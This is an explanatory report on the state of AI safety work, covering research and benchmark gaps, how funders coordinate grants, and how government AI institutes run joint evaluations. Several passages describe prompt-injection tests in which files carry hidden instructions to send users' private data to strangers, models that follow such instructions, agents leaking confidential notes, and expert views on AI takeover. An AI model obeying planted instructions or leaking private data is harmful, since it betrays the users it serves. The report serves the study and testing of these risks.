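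This criticism is less true than it used to be. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), which put safety ahead of ethics for the first time. Almost all of them appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. But 72% covered just three topics: interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or keeping control of untrustworthy AI.

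Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that the field rarely studies the catastrophes it warns about, though such work may appear elsewhere. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found six sets of tests for AI agents that might escape human control, only one of which had passed peer review. If that is typical, the complaint about peer review still holds for the dangers safety researchers consider most serious.

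### What 17 experts disagreed about

Many people inside the field had made the same criticisms earlier. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on interviews held with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, nine said it had relied too much on abstract theory and eight said it was too insular. Two of the eight thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, and another two wanted more contact with universities.

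The experts also disagreed about the danger itself. Seven broadly accepted the best-known story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes power, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what people want from them, and thought that an AI would take over only if a human asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that didn't follow society's rules would destroy people's trust in banks and courts, and that the economy might never recover.

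They disagreed just as much about what to do. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six supporters, but two people spoke against it. Five thought it was probably bad that worries about safety had helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some thought campaigners sounded too extreme, while Krueger thought they were too timid. Others called the early theoretical work a mistake, but Evan Hubinger defended it because there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time.

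The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so each of these numbers is a minimum. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, took part, although several people criticised it. Seventeen interviews from about three years ago can't establish what the field believes now, but they do show why a list of projects wouldn't settle where the gaps are. Belrose and someone who believed the takeover story would probably have found different things missing from it.

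### Overlapping tests and missing ones

The clearest documented overlap is in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Li and colleagues found two benchmarks for the safety of AI agents from 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Teams built them largely independently, with different assumptions about what an attacker might do and different scoring methods.

Nine of the 40 benchmarks focus on the risks of several agents working together, such as collusion. All nine give the agents limited tools in a simulated setting, and none tests how one agent's failure might spread through a system in real use. No benchmark focuses on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, though seven touch on it.

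Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. The resulting rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Grok 4.20 ranked as the most dangerous model on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether it can be hijacked by instructions hidden in emails or other data. These are different dangers, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other.

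Two benchmarks that test for the same danger gave opposite results. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of the InjecAgent tests. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to very capable agents following every instruction they come across, but that doesn't explain why the same agents ignored all of InjecAgent's. InjecAgent is the older benchmark, and its attacks may no longer work on new models, or there may be a mistake in the scoring. Two companies that each ran a different benchmark would reach opposite conclusions about the same agents. Having a second benchmark was useful here because comparing the results revealed the problem.

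*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and counted only seven as popular. The code for 137 had gone stale, and 165 worked only in English. Teams also use the same name for different measurements. A "safety score" may record whether a model withheld forbidden information, or how safe its medical answers were. Solanke concludes that the field's main problem is fragmentation rather than a shortage of tests. A team that needs a test may find it easier to write a new one than to repair abandoned code, which leaves the next team with more tests to sort through.

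More tests don't necessarily cover more risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two tested for unforeseen risks. Five drew on problems that robustness and ethics researchers had already documented, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. The designers of only 72 benchmarks stated which risks they had left out, although a sentence or two on this would help the next team decide what to build.

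The surveys of this overlapping work also overlap, since Yu, Solanke and Li's groups published their catalogues within about five months of each other. Li's group knew of Yu's catalogue and describes it as complementary. The catalogues count benchmarks, not how often people use them, so they can't show how often different organisations run the same test on the same model.

### Work that reviewers call neglected

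Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to find neglected projects in AI safety. He argued that too few people draft laws or explain the dangers of AI to politicians. By a quick estimate, putting ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much money as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. If he is right, the deployment problem gets too little attention. His other main candidate for neglected work was making sure that advanced AI is good for animals, which he thinks gets less than 5% of AI safety resources.

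These are one person's judgements, and Dickens acknowledges their limits. He had three months, spent only an hour on some topics and had no background in policy. He also chose advocacy and animals before he began looking for projects, partly because he already believed they were neglected, so he didn't compare them with gaps in technical research. His report came out before the 2026 midterm elections, in which Tomorrow Together and its opponents campaigned over AI regulation. Political work may be less neglected now, though election campaigning and drafting bills are different kinds of work.

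### Who will train the next researchers?

Finding a research gap doesn't help much if nobody is free to fill it. In late 2025 MATS Research, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many able newcomers wanted to work in AI safety, but technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spare could not grow quickly, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work falls.

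Organisations try to hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would take up time they don't have. This makes sense for each organisation, but they can't all hire people whom someone else has trained. Suppose a nonprofit has six junior researchers and two senior ones, who can each supervise three juniors. If a company hires one of the seniors for a job that involves no supervising, the company gains one researcher, but the nonprofit loses one and can no longer supervise three of its juniors, and the company may never know it had this effect.

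Relying on personal recommendations also makes the field more insular, because able outsiders have nobody to vouch for them. Some interviewees wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of their trainees that employers who had never met the mentor could use. AI companies are even harder for outsiders to enter, because they tend to have their existing engineers, who know the company's systems, build safety methods into their products.

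AI tools may add to the shortage. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. If they hire fewer juniors, fewer people will be available to become senior researchers.

MATS calls its findings impressions and "not a quantitative study". It also has a stake in the subject, as it trains researchers and ends its report by asking for donations. But a shortage of mentors is an awkward finding for a training programme, because it suggests that training more people won't be enough.

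Several fellowships now train people for similar jobs. It isn't clear whether the field would gain more from expanding them or from starting new ones, which might attract different people. In *tilmanr's shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, one participant pointed out that graduates of new or existing programmes still need paid positions, and that there isn't enough money for those positions. Funders would have to pay for the jobs as well as the training.

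## How do funders learn what other funders will do?

A few dozen foundations, funds and wealthy individuals decide whether to fund those jobs, based partly on what each expects the others to do. A funder who thinks Coefficient Giving will renew a group's grant can spend her own money elsewhere, but if she is wrong, the group may have to close. She can look up past grants, read about other funders' priorities or call someone she knows, but she still can't reliably predict what anyone will fund next year.

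### Who gives the money, and how much of it is visible

By Manifund's estimates, AI safety funders may give more than three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | A public post; covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
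| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A hiring page, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its grants page, as an upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private messages |
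| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | Mostly estimates |

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total. Its share would fall to 54% in 2026 under these forecasts, and probably lower, because its $1 billion also covers risks other than AI. The shares are rough because some money is counted in two rows, such as when Coefficient pays for grants that BlueDot hands out.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least visible of the large funders. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models, defence against biological and computer attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants, and it does not take applications for AI safety work. Another funder considering a grant to a biosecurity group that month could not look up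 whether the foundation had already funded the group.

Coefficient publishes far more, but its database has gaps beyond the two missing large grants. It says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025, but the database lists only $324 million that year for its whole AI fund. Smaller funders have gaps too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, left about 123 grants worth $4.9 million out of its public database. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, was due to choose the winners of two AI safety competitions in the summer but had announced none by November.

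Manifund tries to fill these gaps with Trace, a database it launched in August 2026 that covers more than 4,900 grants and $3.5 billion. But Trace can itemise only 9% of the estimated giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is run essentially by one former portfolio manager who moves quickly. Even with a complete database of past grants, a funder would still have to guess what others will fund in the next round.

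Funders will find it harder to guess each other's plans if AI companies make many of their staff and investors rich. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If one per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient gave to the field in 2025. Much of it would come from people who have never made a grant and don't know whom to contact.

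### Waiting, paying twice and backing harmful projects

Suppose a research group needs $600,000 for a project and cannot use more. Two funders each value the project as highly as $1 million of their other grants. Either would pay the full $600,000 if the other didn't, because it would still come out $400,000 ahead. But a funder who waits gains $1 million if the other pays and nothing otherwise. If each thinks the other has a 40% chance of paying, waiting has the same expected value as paying.

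If each then has a 40% chance of paying, and they decide independently, 36% of the time neither pays and the project goes unfunded, although both wanted it. 16% of the time both pay, and the group ends up with $600,000 it cannot use. Exactly one pays in the other 48% of cases. If they had talked, they could have paid $300,000 each and come out $700,000 ahead every time.

The second loss is usually smaller, because most groups can save a surplus for next year. Double funding is less obvious when a large funder tops up whatever others leave unpaid. If a group has a budget of $1 million and a small donor gives it $100,000, the large funder gives $900,000 instead of $1 million. The group is no better off, and the small donor's money has in effect gone to whatever the large funder chooses next. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund complains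 that other evaluators paid too little attention to this. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support projects it can't.

Some projects should get no funding at all. Suppose five funders consider a campaign so aggressive that it would turn lawmakers against AI safety, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse with more funders. With 13, the chance is 75%.

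Requiring a second funder's support works better than giving every funder a veto. With vetoes, the harmful campaign would go ahead only if all five funders misjudged it, which would happen once in 100,000 cases. But if each funder also has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project, vetoes would block 41% of good projects. Requiring a second supporter would cut the chance of funding the campaign from 41% to 8% and would almost never block an ordinary good project. It would block unusual projects more often. If each funder has only a 30% chance of seeing the merit in one, its chance of finding money drops from 83% to 47%.

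A cautious funder needs to know other funders' reasons as well as their grants. If four others have passed on a project, she can't tell from their grants alone whether they thought it was harmful or were each waiting for somebody else to pay. She should fund it only in the second case.

### How the S-process works

The S-process collects those reasons before anyone pays. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Tallinn has supplied most of the fund's money, and Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. A round now goes roughly like this:

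1. Each applicant asks for a fast "speculation grant". About 40 people can approve these from their own budgets, and approval guarantees a place in the round.
2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, look through the applications. For each project they assess, they draw a curve showing how much good every extra dollar would do.
3. They read one another's notes, argue, and redraw their curves.
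4. Software gives each evaluator an imaginary budget and spends it, a little at a time, wherever that evaluator's curve is highest.
5. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they would value putting more money behind each person's advice.
6. The funders see which grants would result, decide how much to give, and can still change the final amounts.

For example, an evaluator might score the first $100,000 for project X at 10, the second at 6 and the third at 2. She scores project Y at 8, 5 and 1. With a budget of $300,000, the software allocates money to X, then Y, then X again, so X gets $200,000 and Y gets $100,000. The funder can see that another $100,000 would go to Y and that the evaluator thinks it would do half as much good as the first $100,000 for X. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can try out many budgets before they commit any money.

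The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are unimpressed, rather than putting projects to a vote, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains. This helps unusual projects that only 30% of funders would appreciate, but also harmful campaigns. In 2025 the fund partly offset this by adding a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves.

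An evaluator can also still wait for another to fund a project they both want funded. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100,000 each and agree on the best project, which needs $100,000. If both are honest about this, they pay half each and have $50,000 left for their second choices. But if Ben expects Ana to support the project, he can leave it off his list. Ana then pays for all of it and has nothing left for her second choice, while Ben's second choice gets his full $100,000.

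Funders' main defence against this is that they can move last. In a conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, Habryka said that funders should look for evaluators who leave a good project for others to support. A funder who catches Ben doing this can send less money through him. This only works if the funder, or someone she trusts, knows the projects well enough to notice what is missing from Ben's list.

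### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched a platform that opens a version of this process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. The platform, described in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), uses ranked lists instead of the curves. An evaluator ranks projects in the order she would fund them if she were the only funder, and states how much each should get before she moves on to the next. Funders can rank projects the same way, or rank the evaluators and rely on their project rankings.

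When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall. If one is giving away $9 million and another $3 million, the first pays $300,000 of a $400,000 grant and the second pays $100,000. If the larger funder would stop at $400,000 but the smaller one thinks the project should get $500,000, they split the first $400,000 the same way and the smaller funder pays the remaining $100,000, bringing its total to $200,000.

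At the end of a round, each funder sets a budget and a list of grants. If one funder changes either, all the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own final grants. Funders can leave at any time before then. Once the round closes, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round on condition that others put in $10 million, so nobody had to worry about being the only one to pay.

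Among funders who join, these rules deal with waiting and paying twice about as well as any rules could. The platform also shares information that funders used to keep separate. It imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and by default every funder and evaluator can see every evaluator's ranking. But it has no vetoes. Habryka doesn't want any, because he hopes people who disagree strongly will still share the cost of the things they agree on. An evaluator who spots a harmful project can argue against it, but the others may not read the argument.

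Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders send through them, so an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This pays for work that used to depend on goodwill, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell funders what they want to hear.

Some projects cannot wait for a funding round to close, so a funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of the award refills the budget and the project receives the other $40,000. The budget loses money only if the round awards the project less than the early grant.

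The platform has published little about how this worked. It expected to announce the first grants around 23 October. By 1 November it had not published a list of grants or a total, though one applicant, the prediction market Manifold, said it had received $275,000. The forecast for the round had grown from about $20 million to $45 million.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round is a better test, because its results are public. Its two funders were Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who, with Cari Tuna, also supplies most of Coefficient's money. Three funders took part in a round in the second half of 2021, although Manifund describes the 2026 round as the fund's first with more than one. Tallinn paid 92% of the 2021 total, so the 2026 round was a much harder test of whether the process could divide the cost of grants between large funders.

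The evaluators recommended $63.13 million in grants, with Tallinn paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Of the 115 grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists, the two share the cost of 70, and Tallinn pays for the other 45 alone. Their contributions vary widely by project. Moskovitz gives Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure $3.0 million, while Tallinn gives it $178,000 and a promise to match up to $493,000 from other donors. Tallinn gives the campaign group PauseAI Global twice as much as Moskovitz does. Of the two, only Tallinn gives to METR.

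The forecasts were much less successful. Before the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to spend $10–20 million through its Main Track and $2–4 million through each of two specialist tracks, one on protecting freedom and one on helping people with little power.

| Evaluators | Forecast | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2–4m | $31.22m |
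| Fairness Track | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Simulated average | None | $10.40m |
| Total | $14–28m | $63.13m |

Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the difference, since Tallinn's share alone exceeded the highest forecast for the whole round. The fund also had plenty of evidence that its forecasts were too low. According to figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every main round since late 2022 had exceeded its forecast, and in 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $14 million against the same forecast of $2–4 million.

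The track names are also misleading. Evaluators on any track can support any project, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A donor who wanted to leave freedom projects to Tallinn would have badly overestimated how much Tallinn was giving them.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators would have supported with more money. Such a list is probably the most useful thing a funder can publish for other funders, because it shows what the funder liked but will not fund.

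Applicants and evaluators had a harder time. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that evaluators had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each, and that some evaluators' curves didn't match their opinions. Applicants waited five months for a decision. The funders set the budgets at the very end, which protected them from gaming but left even evaluators with little idea how much any project would get.

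The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form a view on only 50 projects, and that more than $8 million in speculation grants had been approved in April and May. The critic thought the fund did much more good than harm and had probably achieved more than half of what a better system could. He also hoped its donors would move to Habryka's.

### Who can stop a grant?

The most serious trouble in 2026 concerned grants that might do harm. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Habryka told Chen that the company had blocked speculation grants to about 25 advocacy groups that had been counting on them. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding, and said it had persuaded him to build a rival platform. He is not a neutral source, but the company's chief executive, Ethan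 Ashkie, has admitted that the process caused "confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and left out some applications that evaluators had recommended.

Part of the confusion was about who could stop a grant. The company had asked nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals and answer positively, negatively or not at all. It first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the panel only advises and that the earlier description was a mistake, for which Ashkie takes responsibility.

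A panel like this is a sensible answer to the unilateralist's curse. A single enthusiastic evaluator no longer decides alone, and an odd but valuable project can go ahead despite a few negative answers because no panel member has a veto. But the company still has a veto, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the advice. The company tells evaluators how many answers were positive and how many were negative, but not which organisation gave which.

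The panel members also have interests of their own. The people who know most about a risky proposal often work on the same problem and compete for the same money. Four of the nine members have agreed to let the fund name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of these four received grants in the same round, including just over $1 million for the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five members have chosen to stay anonymous, which makes their interests harder to judge.

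### Shared pots and individual grantmakers

Funders can avoid most of these negotiations by pooling their money and letting one body choose what to fund. The largest example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. Because its backers have already handed over the money, they cannot each wait for another to support the same researcher, or pay that researcher twice. A harmful proposal also has to pass one selection process, whereas with a dozen separate funders it needs approval only from the most optimistic. But a good applicant whom the project turns down loses the chance of money from all its backers at once, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

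Pooled funds also depend on whoever runs them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with philanthropists including Tallinn, and chose the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, to run it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum, the four companies' association, then took over the fund. The fund had raised more than $10 million, but it made no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

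Funders can also coordinate more loosely by inviting applications together. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Britain's research agency ARIA and two other funders offered up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact. The earlier surveys of papers and tests had found little work on this subject. Applicants could write one proposal instead of five. However, Schmidt's website gave the deadline as 9 August, while Google DeepMind gave it as 8 August.

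In regranting, unlike in a pooled fund, a donor gives a budget to someone she trusts, who makes grants alone. Manifund's regrantors can make grants within days, and they do so publicly. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on its quickest grants, so a researcher can start work before a committee would have met. The 40 or so people who approve speculation grants have about $20 million between them to give out.

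With that many individuals, the unilateralist's curse is hard to avoid. If each had only a 1% chance of misjudging a harmful proposal, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 40 would approve it. It makes sense to keep these budgets small and let individuals move fast on projects that could do little damage. A $10,000 grant for a reading group doesn't need a panel, but a national political campaign might, and a few weeks' delay is probably worth it there.

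### One large funder or many small ones?

If one funder gave all the money, nobody would wait for another funder or pay for the same work twice. Coefficient came fairly close to being that sole funder in 2025. Its staff could see most of the field from their own grants, and smaller funders could often find out whether a project had support by asking Coefficient.

The drawback is that a single team's mistakes affect almost everyone. Suppose a large funder and ten small ones each have a 30% chance of seeing the value of an unusual project. If the small funders judge independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one likes it. But the small funders may be able to afford only a pilot. If the project needs $20 million, usually only Coefficient or one of a few others could pay for it, so a rejection from Coefficient is close to final.

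Habryka also told Chen that Coefficient's staff used to publish their thinking and no longer do, so other funders can't follow their reasoning. Habryka runs a competing platform, which gives him a reason to say this, and Coefficient still publishes lists of its grants and of projects it would like to support. But if he is right, smaller funders can copy or avoid Coefficient's choices but can't tell whether those choices were good.

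Adding funders doesn't always add independent judgement. Moskovitz's money reaches AI safety through Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's money goes through the last two, and several people have evaluated grants for both. A project that Moskovitz dislikes could still get money from any of the three funders, since each uses different advisers, but all three would have less money if he stopped giving.

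The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some effort to find advisers who disagree. Its 2025 Fairness Track included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who measured the divide between safety and ethics research. But that track's evaluators recommended only $1.8 million, while the Main and Freedom Tracks each recommended about $14–15 million. Tallinn heard a different view and gave relatively little money to support it, as the process allows.

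Having many funders also takes up applicants' time. grantmaking.ai, a small fund under Manifund, received 581 applications in its first round and gave $1 million to 33 projects. If each application took a day, applicants spent about 18 working days for every grant of roughly $30,000. Sharing applications between funders, as Lightcone Commons does, could save much of this time without giving any one funder control.

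Funders' independence from AI companies is a separate problem, because a dozen funders could all have money in the same two companies. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, since its wealth depends on OpenAI's value and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience team. It could still support excellent research, including research that embarrasses OpenAI, but outsiders can't check whether it does until it publishes its grants.

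A company has less influence over the researchers it funds when the money goes through a publicly run pool. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, but governments and foundations with no stake in the company also contributed. This protects individual researchers better than the project as a whole, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could decline to fund another round if they disliked the results.

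The Astralis Foundation, which mostly supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It raises funds from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and expects to give about $100 million in 2026. That is enough to keep many small groups running if a company's shares fall or its executives become less tolerant of critics. But the foundation is also turning away what may soon be the field's largest source of new money.

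## How do governments share the work of testing and understanding AI?

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't have to ask AI companies for money. But they need the companies' models, and most institutes can't force a company to hand one over.

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up the following February. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government bodies that concentrate on the most advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Most of their work involves evaluations. Staff give a model set tasks to find out, for example, how much it could help someone break into a computer network. The institutes also do research, write guidelines for industry and meet their counterparts abroad. The European Union's AI Office does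 much the same work but also enforces the AI Act.

Most of these bodies are small. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the established institutes each had 20 to 30 staff in late 2024 and typically a budget of about $10 million a year. Britain's institute was the exception, with a budget of roughly £50 million.

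### Why one government may not be able to use another's results

The institutes have so few staff that it would make sense for one to test a new model and the others to read its report. But two institutes can run what looks like the same test and get different scores, because one phrased the questions differently or limited the model to shorter answers. An official who sees only the score can't tell how the test was run.

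A test result may also apply only to the language tested. When the American institute tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in fourteen languages in 2024, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. A Kenyan official would learn little from the English score about how well the model works for Swahili speakers.

Secrecy is harder to fix. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as openly as they can, but should withhold test questions about biological or nuclear weapons and ways to get round a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives two reasons. The details could help criminals, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. Both are good reasons, but a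 foreign official who can't see the questions has to trust that they were the right ones. CSIS adds that the law may stop institutes from sharing sensitive information about a model at all.

Companies also choose which institutes can test their models before release. The British institute does so routinely because it has built up voluntary arrangements with the leading developers. An institute without such arrangements has to wait until the model is released or rely on British testing.

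### The network and its change of name

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, several of which did not yet exist. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent and seemed likely to join, but Kenya became the tenth member instead. The network met for the first time in San Francisco that November. Its ten members, then and in 2026, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

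In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and including countries at every level of development. The network qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share any particular result.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not say who wanted to drop the word "safety". The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American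 institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The network's work has changed along with its name, at least partly. *Best Practice* (July 2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run ready-made automated tests. It presents testing largely as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. It leaves out how to interpret results, which was one of the priorities in 2024. It also leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Those three topics cover much of what worries governments about advanced AI. The members say they will turn to agents next.

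The remaining advice, which is useful if modest, is for evaluators to write down what they are measuring before they start, score every model in the same way, and check automated scores against human judgement on a sample of answers. A business that has never tested a model could follow it. The American government also uses the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", which CAISI (2026) wrote that it would continue to do.

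### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

The joint tests show how far the institutes are from being able to swap results. In October and November 2024, just before the launch, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 on a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples first, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. The Singaporeans still measured a score of 89.9%, while the Americans measured 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams then shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

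A second disagreement came from differences in method rather than a mistake. On a test of reading comprehension that included unanswerable questions, the British team scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions. Their score was closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score was closer to what it does with a plain request. A government worried about determined criminals needs the American figure, but a tax office choosing a chatbot might be better off with the British one.

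In the network's second exercise, in early 2025, the institutes translated 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* by Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026), lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. The United States is also missing from the third exercise, although that exercise used American software for some tests.

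That third exercise moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes gave two models the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction or did the harmless job safely. The better model passed between 33% and 57% of the time, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%.

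Native speakers noticed things that the scores didn't show. Canada's team, which handled Farsi, found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even when a file contained an attack. This seemed to be because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, including the attacker's, not because they were more careful. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, although the pass rates alone suggest the opposite.

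The institutes also tried to save labour by using two other models to mark the agents' work. The models' marks differed from those of human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. In one case, a model's output described an agent starting a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

Britain, Australia and the EU ran a separate set of hacking tests, changing one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and models solved almost no extra tasks when the limit on the text they could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Faults in the tests mattered more. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused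 four out of ten attempts to fail. In one of the two sets of tests, 13% to 40% of failures, depending on the model, showed signs of a fault in the simulated computer.

Even the write-up has a slip of this kind. In the statistical analysis, adding more randomness to a model's output hurt model E but not model F, while the closing recommendations reverse the two. The report names 70 contributors, yet the error still reached the published version.

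The best test of whether one country's test results hold in another came in June 2026, when Singapore and South Korea agreed on the tasks and the marking but built everything else separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 office and household jobs that each gave an agent an opportunity to reveal something private. In one, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting, using notes that mentioned possibly suing that company. Each country's institute ran three models ten times on every job. The table shows how often a model did the whole job correctly and leaked nothing.

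| Who designed the jobs | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

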